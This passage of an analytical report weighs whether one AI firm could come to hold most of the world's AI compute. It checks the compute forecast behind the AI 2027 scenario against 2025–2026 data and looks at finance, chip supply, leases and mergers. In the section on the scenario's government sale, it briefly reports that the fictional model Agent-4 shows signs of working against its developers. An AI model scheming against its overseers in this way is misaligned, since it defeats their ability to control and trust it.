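| Google's frontier AI | 6% | 7.9% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 6.0% | 11% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2% | 3.2% | 9% or 12% |
| Meta's frontier AI | 4% | 5.0% | 6% |
| Frontier AI in China | 2% or 3% | no estimate | 12% |

The forecast gives two figures for xAI's share of compute. Its text on users gives 12%, but it also describes xAI as using only the chips it owns, which are 9% of the total. The shares of all users add up to about 100% only if xAI's is 9%.

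With xAI at 9%, the five American developers together would have 62% of the world's AI compute. They had about 22% of the sold stock at the end of 2024 and 31% a year later. If their share grew by the same factor in each of the next two years, it would reach about 60%, so the forecast's combined total looks plausible. But that is a big assumption to base on a single year's growth.

China's total share stays at around 13% in the forecast, but nearly all of it moves to frontier AI. In the scenario, this happens because the government merges the country's AI companies into one effort. The rest of the United States and the rest of the world end up with 11% each.

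Google's 16% looks too high. Dean assumed that Google would own 18% of the world's compute and devote 90% of it to frontier AI, up from about 30% in 2024. But Google Cloud uses about half of Google's AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks Gemini accounts for only about 35% of that half. Even if DeepMind got everything that Cloud didn't use, its share of Google's compute would be:

$$0.50 \times 0.35 + 0.50 = 67.5\%$$

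That would be about 12% of the world total instead of 16%. Reaching 90% would require Google to stop serving most of its other cloud customers, but in 2026 it has been renting and selling more of its chips to Anthropic.

### How much of it the leader owns

In the forecast, the leading company owns only about 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027. Dean expected it to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to spend about $90 billion on them, enough to buy 6 million H100e at $15,000 each.

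A company that uses 20% of the world's AI compute and owns 6% has to rent the other 14%, which is more than three-quarters of the compute that Microsoft would own in the forecast. According to the scenario's notes, OpenBrain has its 20% "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider". OpenBrain therefore depends on the companies it rents from almost as much as OpenAI did in 2025.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon would each own 18% of the world's compute, together about three times as much as the leading lab. Meta and xAI would own 9% each, the four largest Chinese technology companies 8% between them, other American companies 9%, and the rest of the world 5%.

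Frontier labs have begun to buy chips about when Dean expected, although the clearest case so far is Anthropic rather than OpenAI. If Anthropic owns the full gigawatt of TPUs that Broadcom is due to supply in 2026, it will have nearly 3% of all AI compute sold by the end of that year.

### The government sale that takes OpenBrain to half

The story splits in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their most advanced model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, and in the "slowdown" ending, it stops and builds safer models.

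In the online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the leading lab, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027. All American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. That month, White House officials draw up a plan to take data centres from other American developers and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens to catch up. They would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies for national defence.

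The president carries out a version of this plan in the slowdown ending. Changing course has narrowed OpenBrain's lead over its main Chinese rival, so in November 2027 the government effectively shuts down the frontier AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share from 20% to 50%, five times China's share.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that OpenBrain gets 50% rather than the full 70% because the remaining 20% is in small clusters, runs critical applications, or would be too hard to secure.

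The sale works only because the other companies' leaders accept token payments in return for positions in the merged project and don't sue. Otherwise, the government would have to pay market prices or fight in court, and either could take longer than the few weeks the scenario allows.

Getting to 50% also requires the industry to be much more concentrated than it was in 2025. OpenBrain has to gain 30 percentage points. In Dean's projections, the four other large American developers have 42% between them, so they would have to give up about 71% of it:

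$$\frac{50\% - 20\%}{42\%} \approx 71\%$$

(The scenario has five trailing companies, so the actual fraction would be a little lower.) At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 10.9% of the running stock and the other four had 27.5%. The same sale would have given OpenAI:

$$10.9\% + 0.71 \times 27.5\% \approx 30\%$$

Taking all the compute the four rivals used would have raised the leading lab's share to only 38%. To raise it to half, the government would also have had to take chips from cloud customers or from advertising and recommendation systems.

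Anthropic rents most of its compute, which would also complicate the sale because it can't sell chips it doesn't own. The government would need Amazon and Google to transfer Anthropic's leases, or it would have to get nearly all of the 30 percentage points from Google, Meta and xAI, whose labs use 31% in the forecast.

In the race ending, OpenBrain pulls ahead through faster research instead of a transfer of chips. Both endings later put most AI chips under a single system that doesn't belong to a company. American and Chinese superintelligent AIs negotiate a treaty, and both countries replace the AIs running on their chips with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. In the slowdown ending, the treaty can hold once a "supermajority" of the chips on both sides run the new AI.

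In the scenario, market growth alone takes OpenBrain to 20% of the world's AI compute. One company reaches about half only through the sale, which is a political step.

### Comparing the forecast with 2025

The forecast was close on most of the main figures for 2025. The table uses OpenAI as the leader.

| | Forecast for late 2025 | Measured, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
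| Leader's compute | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
| Leader's share | 9% | 8.7% of sold, 10.9% of running |
| Leader's power | 2 GW | 1.9 GW |
| Leader's spending on compute in 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |

Both sides of the table use the same unit. The forecast rates the H100 at about 15,800 on an index that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, which matches 1,979 teraFLOP/s times 8 bits. The forecast leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, such as Nvidia's H20, but these make up very little of the total.

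Dean's world total is partly right by luck, because it started too high and grew too slowly, and the two errors mostly cancelled out. Dean put the total at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's data give 6.7 million. Most of the difference probably comes from Dean's assumption that 2 million H100e existed before 2023, which looks too high, since Nvidia sold only about 270,000 in all of 2022. The industry then sold 13.3 million H100e in 2025, more than the 11 million Dean expected.

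OpenAI had 8.7% of the chips that had been sold, close to the forecast's 9%. This is the fairer comparison because Dean built the world total from chips that companies had produced. OpenAI's share of the chips that were running was already above the forecast, at about 11%, or more if chips took longer than a quarter to deploy.

The match also depends on Epoch AI's choice to leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Including them would raise OpenAI's share of the sold stock to 11%. Dean started from what OpenAI paid to rent chips, which presumably leaves them out too, so 8.7% is the better figure for this comparison.

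The growth of the share is a more demanding test than its level, and here the forecast did well with either denominator. OpenAI went from 5.7% to 8.7% of the sold stock during 2025, and from 7.9% to 10.9% of the running stock:

$$\frac{8.7}{5.7} \approx 1.5 \qquad\qquad \frac{10.9}{7.9} \approx 1.4$$

Dean's forecast underestimated both growth rates by about the same proportion. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold (forecast: 3.4-fold), and the sold stock grew threefold (forecast: 2.25-fold). The result relies on the power-based estimate of OpenAI's compute, since the spending-based estimate shows almost no rise in OpenAI's share.

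### Power, spending and owners

The scenario is less accurate about how much compute a megawatt provides. A note on late 2025 gives OpenBrain 2.5 million H100e and 2 GW, or 1,250 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI had nearly the same power but only about 892 H100e per megawatt, because many of its chips were older. Even a fleet of only GB200s would have provided 1,211. The 2.5 million H100e is also about 14% of the forecast's world total, well above the 9% in Dean's own table.

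The forecast for the whole world also assumes too little power per H100e. Dean expected 18 million H100e to need 15 GW at the end of 2025, or about 830 watts each. The 16 million that were actually running needed nearly 20 GW for the computing equipment alone, or about 1,250 watts each. This error hardly changes the leader's share, since it affects every developer's chips, but converting the scenario's gigawatts into chips at the scenario's own rate will overestimate compute.

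The two spending figures come from different parts of Dean's forecast, which doesn't reconcile them. The $16 billion figure is close to the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent, and the $12.5 billion figure is 23% too low. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate, it averaged about 0.9 million H100e over the year, compared with 1 million in the forecast. OpenAI therefore spent about $18,000 per H100e for the year, more than the $12,500 and $16,000 that the forecast's two figures imply.

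Dean was less accurate about the companies that own the chips. The forecast gives how much compute each of five companies would gain in 2025. Adding this to what each had at the end of 2024 gives the following totals. (Amazon's starting share is not stated in the text, so its total uses what is left after subtracting everyone else's.)

| Owner | Forecast, end of 2025 (H100e) | Measured, end of 2025 (H100e) |
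|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.0 million | 5 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | just under 3.5 million |
| Amazon | about 3.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | 2.25 million |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 1.5 million | 0.55 million |

The largest proportional error is for xAI, which Dean expected to spend $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. If xAI's share had grown as fast as the forecast assumed, it would have had almost as much compute as OpenAI by the end of the year.

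Google's share rose, although Dean had expected it to fall from 21% at the end of 2024 to 18% by the end of 2027 because Google already had more compute than its competitors and less need to expand. Epoch AI measured it at 25% at the end of 2025. Google's share of ownership could still fall by 2027, partly because it has started selling TPUs to other companies, a factor that isn't in the forecast.

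The forecast also keeps the combined share of the four largest owners other than Oracle at about 63% of the world's compute from 2024 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that these four already had about 66% at the end of 2025, and that the combined share of the four and Oracle had been rising.

These comparisons are not fully independent. Dean used Epoch AI's trend in chip efficiency and its estimates of how much compute the largest owners had at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also thanked Dean, among others, for feedback on its May 2026 article about the labs' shares. The overlap matters little for the leader's compute, because Epoch AI's estimate relies mainly on power figures that OpenAI published after the forecast came out.

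### Comparing the forecast with 2026

Dean's forecast for 2026 can only be compared with projections. Dean expected 40 million H100e worldwide by the end of the year. The industry is on course to have sold about 52 million by then, of which about 41 million will be running if the lag between sale and operation is one quarter.

The forecast therefore matches the running stock for 2026, but its figure for the leader's share in 2025 matched the sold stock. Choosing the closer definition each year could make the forecast look consistently accurate. Measured against the sold stock in both years, which fits Dean's method best, the forecast was 10% too low for 2025 and will be about 23% too low for 2026.

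The forecast puts the leader's share at 14% for April 2026 to March 2027. The central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2026 is 15% of the running stock, with a range of 10% to 20%. The same compute would be about 12% of the sold stock. The forecast is close to both figures, but the range is too wide for this agreement to be strong evidence for the forecast.

The power forecast again looks accurate. The AI Futures Project gives OpenBrain 6 GW at the end of 2026, and most forecasts for OpenAI are between 5 and 6 GW. Spending has probably risen faster than Dean expected. The forecast has the leader spending $30 billion or $40 billion on compute in 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion.

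OpenAI's plans for 2027 are also close to the scenario. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, and Dean gives the leader about 10 GW by December. But Dean expected those 10 GW to provide 15 to 20 million H100e, whereas GB300s, at 1,142 H100e per megawatt, would provide about 11 million. Rubin chips should provide more per megawatt, but the average will depend on how many older chips are still in use.

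If OpenAI's share continued to grow at the rates in the forecast, it would reach 17% to 20% of the sold stock by the end of 2027, or 21% to 25% of the running stock:

$$8.7\% \times 1.4^2 \approx 17\% \qquad 8.7\% \times 1.5^2 \approx 20\%$$

$$10.9\% \times 1.4^2 \approx 21\% \qquad 10.9\% \times 1.5^2 \approx 25\%$$

The scenario's 20% is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from 2025, though it may be a little low as a share of the compute in operation.

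### How the authors graded themselves

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Compute was one of the more accurate categories, with growth judged "mostly on pace".

The exception was the size of the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they were very unsure. This is consistent with the figures for OpenAI's total compute, because a company can quadruple its fleet and use the extra chips for experiments, smaller training runs and serving customers.

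Seven of the 15 predictions they graded were about compute, so they averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the result. Counting every prediction equally would have raised the average pace to 75%. They think the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of compute, which a correct forecast of chip supplies doesn't resolve.

Their article doesn't grade the leader's share separately, but it does estimate the leader's head start. The scenario has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the top American developers at zero to two months. Dean's argument that a lead reinforces itself is weaker when the lead is so small, because customers and investors can easily turn to another company. Two or three labs are then more likely to grow together, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, than one is to pull far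 ahead.

### Other scenarios

Other scenarios and models mostly describe how much compute the world or a country will have, or how much a training run will use, without specifying the leading developer's share.

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on Dean's forecast but divides the world's compute by region. In the scenario, total compute grows from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because the supply of lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns is limited. By 2031 the United States has a little under 70% of the total, China 15%, Europe 5% and the rest of the world 11%.

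Given these regional shares, a developer that relies on data centres in the United States would need more than 70% of the country's compute to have more than half of the world's. In a version where Europe builds much more, the American share of the world's compute falls by nine percentage points, and the developer would need more than 80% of American compute.

Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, which makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips are less efficient. It puts China's current share at about 11.5% by power but about 5% in H100 equivalents. The 5% matches Epoch AI's figure for official purchases, so it apparently leaves out smuggled chips. The choice of unit matters less for comparing American developers, whose chips are more alike.

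The slower growth and China's rise to 15% both follow newer work by the AI Futures Project that was unpublished when Europe 2031 came out. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "the least bad plan we currently know of". The plan describes what the group thinks should happen, so measurements can't test it as they can test Dean's forecast.

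Models of AI takeoff, which estimate how quickly AI could improve once it does its own research, can also work without assuming the developer's share of world compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo use one called the AI Futures Model, and they expect progress to slow as the growth of training compute and research staff slows. A calculation like this uses the growth rate of the developer's own compute, and for a given rate the result is the same whether the developer has 10% or 40% of the world total. The share matters only indirectly, because a developer that already has 40% can't keep growing much faster than the industry for long.

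*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. It counts growth in orders of magnitude (tenfold steps), a method that also doesn't require a figure for one company's share. A later review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), graded eight of the essays' main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

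The one wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This also matters for Dean's forecast, in which the share of compute used by the rest of the United States falls from 23% to 11%. That group includes companies that run open models on rented chips. If their models remain competitive, these companies will have the revenue to keep renting, and the leading labs will find it harder to take over their share.

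## Whether one firm could come to hold most of it

There is no evidence that any firm has ever owned or used most of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the chips sold, and the largest user, either OpenAI or Google DeepMind, had about 12% of those running. People who expect much more concentration point out that the top labs' compute is growing faster than the world's, and that these labs earn more from each chip than other users do.

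### How long the headroom would last

A lab can outgrow the industry only while there is headroom, meaning compute that others now use or would otherwise buy. In Epoch AI's May 2026 article, Josh You gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five:

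$$20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{2.5} \approx 41\% \qquad\qquad 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{5} \approx 84\%$$

You calls this a naive illustration. At the same growth rates, a single firm that starts with 12% needs about five years to pass half:

$$12\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{5} \approx 51\%$$

For the leader at the end of 2025, that would be the end of 2030, but the date depends heavily on the growth rates. The table also uses the 2.6-fold world growth that Li measured and the threefold growth that OpenAI would achieve in 2026 if it ended the year with 5 GW.

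| Labs' growth per year | World's growth per year | Two labs go from 20% to half | One lab goes from 12% to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.2 years | 5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 6.4 years | 10 years |

All of these growth rates are plausible for 2026, so the arithmetic can't say whether a majority is three years away or ten.

It does show how much of each year's new compute the lab would have to get. If the lab's compute quadruples while the world's triples, then:

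$$\text{share of additions} = \text{share of stock} \times \frac{4 - 1}{3 - 1}$$

To quadruple its compute in the first year, a lab with 12% of the world's stock needs 18% of that year's additions. By the start of the fifth year, it has 38% of the stock and needs 57% of the additions. A lab with two-thirds of the stock would need every new chip in the world. Above that share, it could not quadruple again without taking over chips that others were already using.

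### Outbidding other users

Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, explains why the labs might get such a large share of the new chips. A megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. It can therefore pay far more to rent compute than most other users could afford, and spend the profit on compute for training.

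Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027, with their share reaching half by the end of that year. If the trend continues, the two would control most of the world's usable computing power by late 2028. They are competitors, however, and Patel does not predict that either will have a majority alone.

Anthropic's accounts support part of the argument. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers. That is almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent on serving, even more than Patel's figures imply.

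But a lab also needs compute for research, which doesn't earn anything right away. Across the whole company, Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If its capacity averaged 2.4 GW in the third quarter, as estimated earlier, its annualized revenue was about $28 million per megawatt. At that level Anthropic can still outbid many users, but its margin shrank as it bought more compute, because much of the addition came from expensive short-term deals.

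Both figures are also averages, but what a lab can afford to pay for one more megawatt depends on what that megawatt would earn. That could be less than the average if the most valuable work already has enough compute. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, so extra capacity probably earns a lot for now.

Scarcity helps the labs' competitors too. Patel points out that anyone can rent a rack of GB300s, download an open-weight model such as Kimi and make money at current prices. That has already started to push prices up. Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of new compute in 2028, and doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would sell that much at any price.

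Delays to new models would also weaken the labs' bids. In August, Patel argued that safety concerns and regulation were keeping the labs' best models off the market and lowering their revenue per megawatt. OpenAI has since released Astra, one of his examples.

### Checking the 2028 prediction

Patel gives enough numbers to check whether two labs could have most of the world's compute by the end of 2028. The table uses the midpoint of each range.

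| Year | New compute worldwide | Taken by the two labs | Two labs' new compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | 30% | 9 GW |
| 2027 | 50 GW | 45% | 22.5 GW |
| 2028 | 70 GW | 75% | 52.5 GW |
| Total | 150 GW | | 84 GW |

The world had about 20 GW running at the end of 2025, of which the two labs used 3.3 GW:

$$\frac{3.3 + 84}{20 + 150} \approx 51\%$$

The two labs' share of compute would be higher than their share of electrical power, because more of their chips would be new. If each year's chips do 50% more computation per watt than the previous year's, the two labs would have nearly 60% of the compute. This result depends mostly on 2028. If they took half of that year's additions instead of three-quarters, they would have about 41% of the electrical power and 45% of the compute.

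The labs' own plans are much smaller. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing The Information, writes that Anthropic plans to grow from 5 GW at the end of 2026 to 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, the two labs together would add about 11 GW in 2027, or 22% of Patel's 50 GW. If the 50 GW includes cooling and other building loads, their combined share would be about 29%, still well below 40%.

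The gap is wider for 2028. Even if OpenAI reached its 2030 target of 30 GW two years early, the two labs would have about 45 GW in 2028, or roughly a quarter of the world's 170 GW. Labs do revise their plans upwards. By August, OpenAI had raised its forecast of compute spending through 2030 from $665 billion to about $750 billion, as 龙 reports, but that 13% increase is far too small to double its capacity.

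Revenue would also have to grow extremely fast. At $25 million per megawatt, the low end of what Patel thinks the labs would have to pay, 87 GW would cost about $2.2 trillion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two labs' combined revenue at $105 billion a year in August 2026, more than triple the January figure. If it then tripled every year, it would reach about $1.4 trillion by the end of 2028. The labs could cover part of the difference with investors' money, and older contracts would cost less per megawatt. Even so, joint dominance by 2028 would require almost every factor to favor the labs.

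### Why one firm is much harder than two

A single firm has to outgrow its closest rivals as well as the rest of the world. OpenAI had about 59% of the compute that it and Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If that split stayed the same, the two would need 84% of the world's compute before OpenAI alone had half:

$$\frac{50\%}{0.595} \approx 84\%$$

If two developers had equal amounts of compute, neither could have a majority of the world's total. OpenAI had 1.74 million of the 6.15 million H100 equivalents that the five frontier developers used. If the five kept those relative sizes and together took every AI chip in the world, OpenAI would have 28% of the world's AI compute.

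One lab could pull ahead of the others through what You and Bye call the compute feedback loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes the AI better. The loop would be stronger if AI took over most of the research. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company describes this loop as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if the loop fails.

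So far, more compute has not been enough to keep a lab ahead. OpenAI used more than Anthropic throughout 2025, yet Anthropic overtook it in revenue in 2026. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, compared with a little over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI during that period. Because the lead has changed so easily, neither company has turned a better product into lasting control of the chip supply.

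Even a lab with a decisive lead couldn't simply buy a majority at once. The world will probably have about 42 GW of IT power running at the end of 2026. Renting half of it at $12.3 million per megawatt, the price OpenAI was paying a year earlier, would cost:

$$21{,}000\ \text{MW} \times \$12.3\ \text{million} \approx \$260\ \text{billion a year}$$

That is about two and a half times the combined August revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a buyer on that scale would drive up the price. Much of the capacity is also under long contracts with other customers. You gives this as a reason why the labs may find it hard to keep raising their share, although they can sometimes buy out existing users.

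Some of the largest fleets may never come on the market. Google and Meta owned about 36% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies about 8%. If none of these were available, another firm would need almost 90% of everything else to reach half. That is too strict, since Google rents out about half of its AI compute. Leaving only the other half of Google's fleet off the market, the firm would need:

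$$\frac{50\%}{100\% - 12.5\% - 11\% - 8\%} \approx 73\%$$

Google would start from a stronger position. But if it had ended every cloud contract at the end of 2025 and given all its running chips to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had only about 21% of the world's running compute.

New competitors are also expanding. SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* estimates that SpaceX is on track to build about 10 GW by the end of 2027, with capital spending comparable to that of Amazon's cloud business or Google. If SpaceX keeps that compute for its own lab, the leader's share will be smaller. If it rents the compute to Anthropic or OpenAI, their shares will grow, but SpaceX will still own the chips.

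### The limits of chip production

Once a lab uses most of the world's compute, it can grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. You calculates that maintaining fourfold growth at that point would require capital spending to more than double every year. A dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, so the increase needed is:

$$\frac{4}{1.3} \approx 3.1\text{-fold a year}$$

Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and slightly more than tripled in each of the next two years, it would reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029. You thinks growth that fast would be possible only if AI began to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

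Factories would limit growth even if the money were available. According to Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview Patel gave in March, making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of the most advanced processors, 6,000 of a slightly older kind and 170,000 of memory. Making that much every year would require about 3.5 EUV scanners, the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

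About 300 scanners are in use. ASML ships about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 a year by 2030, which would allow at most about 200 GW of new AI compute a year. Reaching that maximum would take about 700 scanners, nearly all that would exist by then, leaving almost no output for phones and ordinary computers.

OpenAI has talked about adding a gigawatt a week. That would be 52 GW a year, about a quarter of the 200 GW maximum and almost three-quarters of the 70 GW that Patel expects the industry to add in 2028. OpenAI plans to have a total of 30 GW by 2030, so a gigawatt a week is probably a distant ambition.

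In the August interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that such large profits should make suppliers expand faster. By his estimate, investing about $6 billion in chip factories adds a gigawatt of production a year, and each gigawatt could earn around $100 billion a year. Over five years, the investment would bring in more than $1 trillion. Dylan Patel agreed that production would eventually respond but thought it would take years, because demand has to pass down a long chain of suppliers. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's scanners, had only recently accepted that it needed to supply enough for 100 scanners a year.

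The leader's share can rise even when production is slow, if it can outbid everyone else. Any given growth in its own fleet then raises its share faster, because total supply is growing slowly. But the leader has to take compute that others would have used, and this gets more expensive as it continues, because the remaining users are the ones who value their compute most.

### Whether lenders will pay for it

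Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, uses Anthropic as a case study. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centres when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the project and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

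About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments go towards repaying the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it covers losses on $30 billion of the debt up to a limit. The other $15.2 billion or so pays for 1.43 GW of data centre capacity at five sites. The tenant is a cloud company called Fluidstack, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent.

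Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't. They were therefore willing to take some risk on Anthropic, but Broadcom supports 87% of the money for the chips. The financing is good evidence that a fast-growing lab can fund a gigawatt or two with help from its suppliers.

Holding a majority of the world's AI compute would take far more money. The chips and buildings in the case study cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the upper figure of $50 billion that The Information attributes to Nvidia's chief executive. At $45 billion per gigawatt, half of the 70 GW that Patel expects in 2028 would cost about $1.6 trillion, more than 30 times the debt that Hutcheson traced. The $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has on hand would buy about 3 GW.

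Lenders also seemed more nervous by the autumn. Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, described growing fear and exasperation among them in October. Later that month, according to Cape Fear Advisors, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had almost shut out companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with many of those companies, so there is reason for some caution about his claim. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that if its suppliers can't get financing, contracted capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

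Neither Hoffman nor Musk was responding to the case study. Anthropic could still raise money. In early November, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* on a transaction nearly twice the size of the one Hutcheson had analysed. Lenders seem to be distinguishing between labs with powerful backers and smaller cloud companies without them. That could slow the whole industry while increasing the leading labs' share of it.

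In the longer run, the investment needed is very large even for the richest companies. *SemiAnalysis创始人：到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* (许) reports Patel's forecast that the industry will invest about $11 trillion between 2024 and 2029 and will need to borrow more than $5 trillion of it.

A lab may also decide not to borrow as much as it could. In March, Patel described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as cautious about buying compute because he feared bankruptcy if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Labs face this risk because their costs are fixed further ahead than their income. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. A company trying to secure most of the world's compute would take this risk on a much larger scale.

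### Tenants and landlords

If one firm came to use most of the world's AI compute, it would probably rent much of it. The firm would decide what to run on the rented chips, so it could use them for research and for serving customers, but their owner would decide who gets them when the lease ends and could sometimes end the lease early.

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly that could happen. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported from SpaceX's filing that the agreement announced in May was to run for three years, but that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the notice period can begin only after the initial terms of the two current agreements end, in January and March 2027. Either company could therefore end one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

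SpaceX may already supply about a third of Anthropic's compute. SpaceX's biggest customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the same quarter. If these are the same payments, SpaceX provided 810 MW of Anthropic's 2,400 MW, by the earlier estimate.

Losing the deal might hurt SpaceX more than Anthropic, since Anthropic brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX compute first, because it is so expensive. But if Anthropic still needed the chips when SpaceX wanted them back for its own models, Anthropic's share of world compute could drop sharply within months. A lab with 52% of the world's compute would lose its majority if it rented 5% of the world's compute from one company and that company ended the lease.

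Other leases give the tenant more security. In Hutcheson's case study, the financing company owns the TPUs, but Anthropic can use them for five years as long as it pays. If these are the TPUs that Broadcom is due to supply in 2026, they should not count towards Anthropic's owned compute.

Patel thinks Jensen Huang steers chips to smaller cloud companies because Nvidia would be in a weak position if a few hyperscalers dominated, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. Steering chips this way makes it harder for one company to own most of them, but it does little to stop one lab from using most of them, because the smaller cloud companies can all rent their chips to the same lab.

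### Mergers

A merger could quickly raise a firm's share, but no merger of two companies would have created a majority at the end of 2025. Google and Microsoft, the two largest owners, together owned 42% of the chips sold. Adding Amazon would have brought the total to 55%. Among users, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had about 21% of running compute, and all five frontier developers together had 38%.

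The one recent merger involving a frontier developer made xAI part of SpaceX, but it did not combine the compute of two leading labs. SpaceX has also acquired an option to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, as part of a deal to share the Colossus chips. You describes the deal as something between a cloud contract and an acquisition.

Any merger large enough to matter would presumably need approval from competition authorities in several countries, unless a government arranged it, as in *AI 2027*. A lab can gain compute from a rival without a merger, as Anthropic did by renting Colossus 1.
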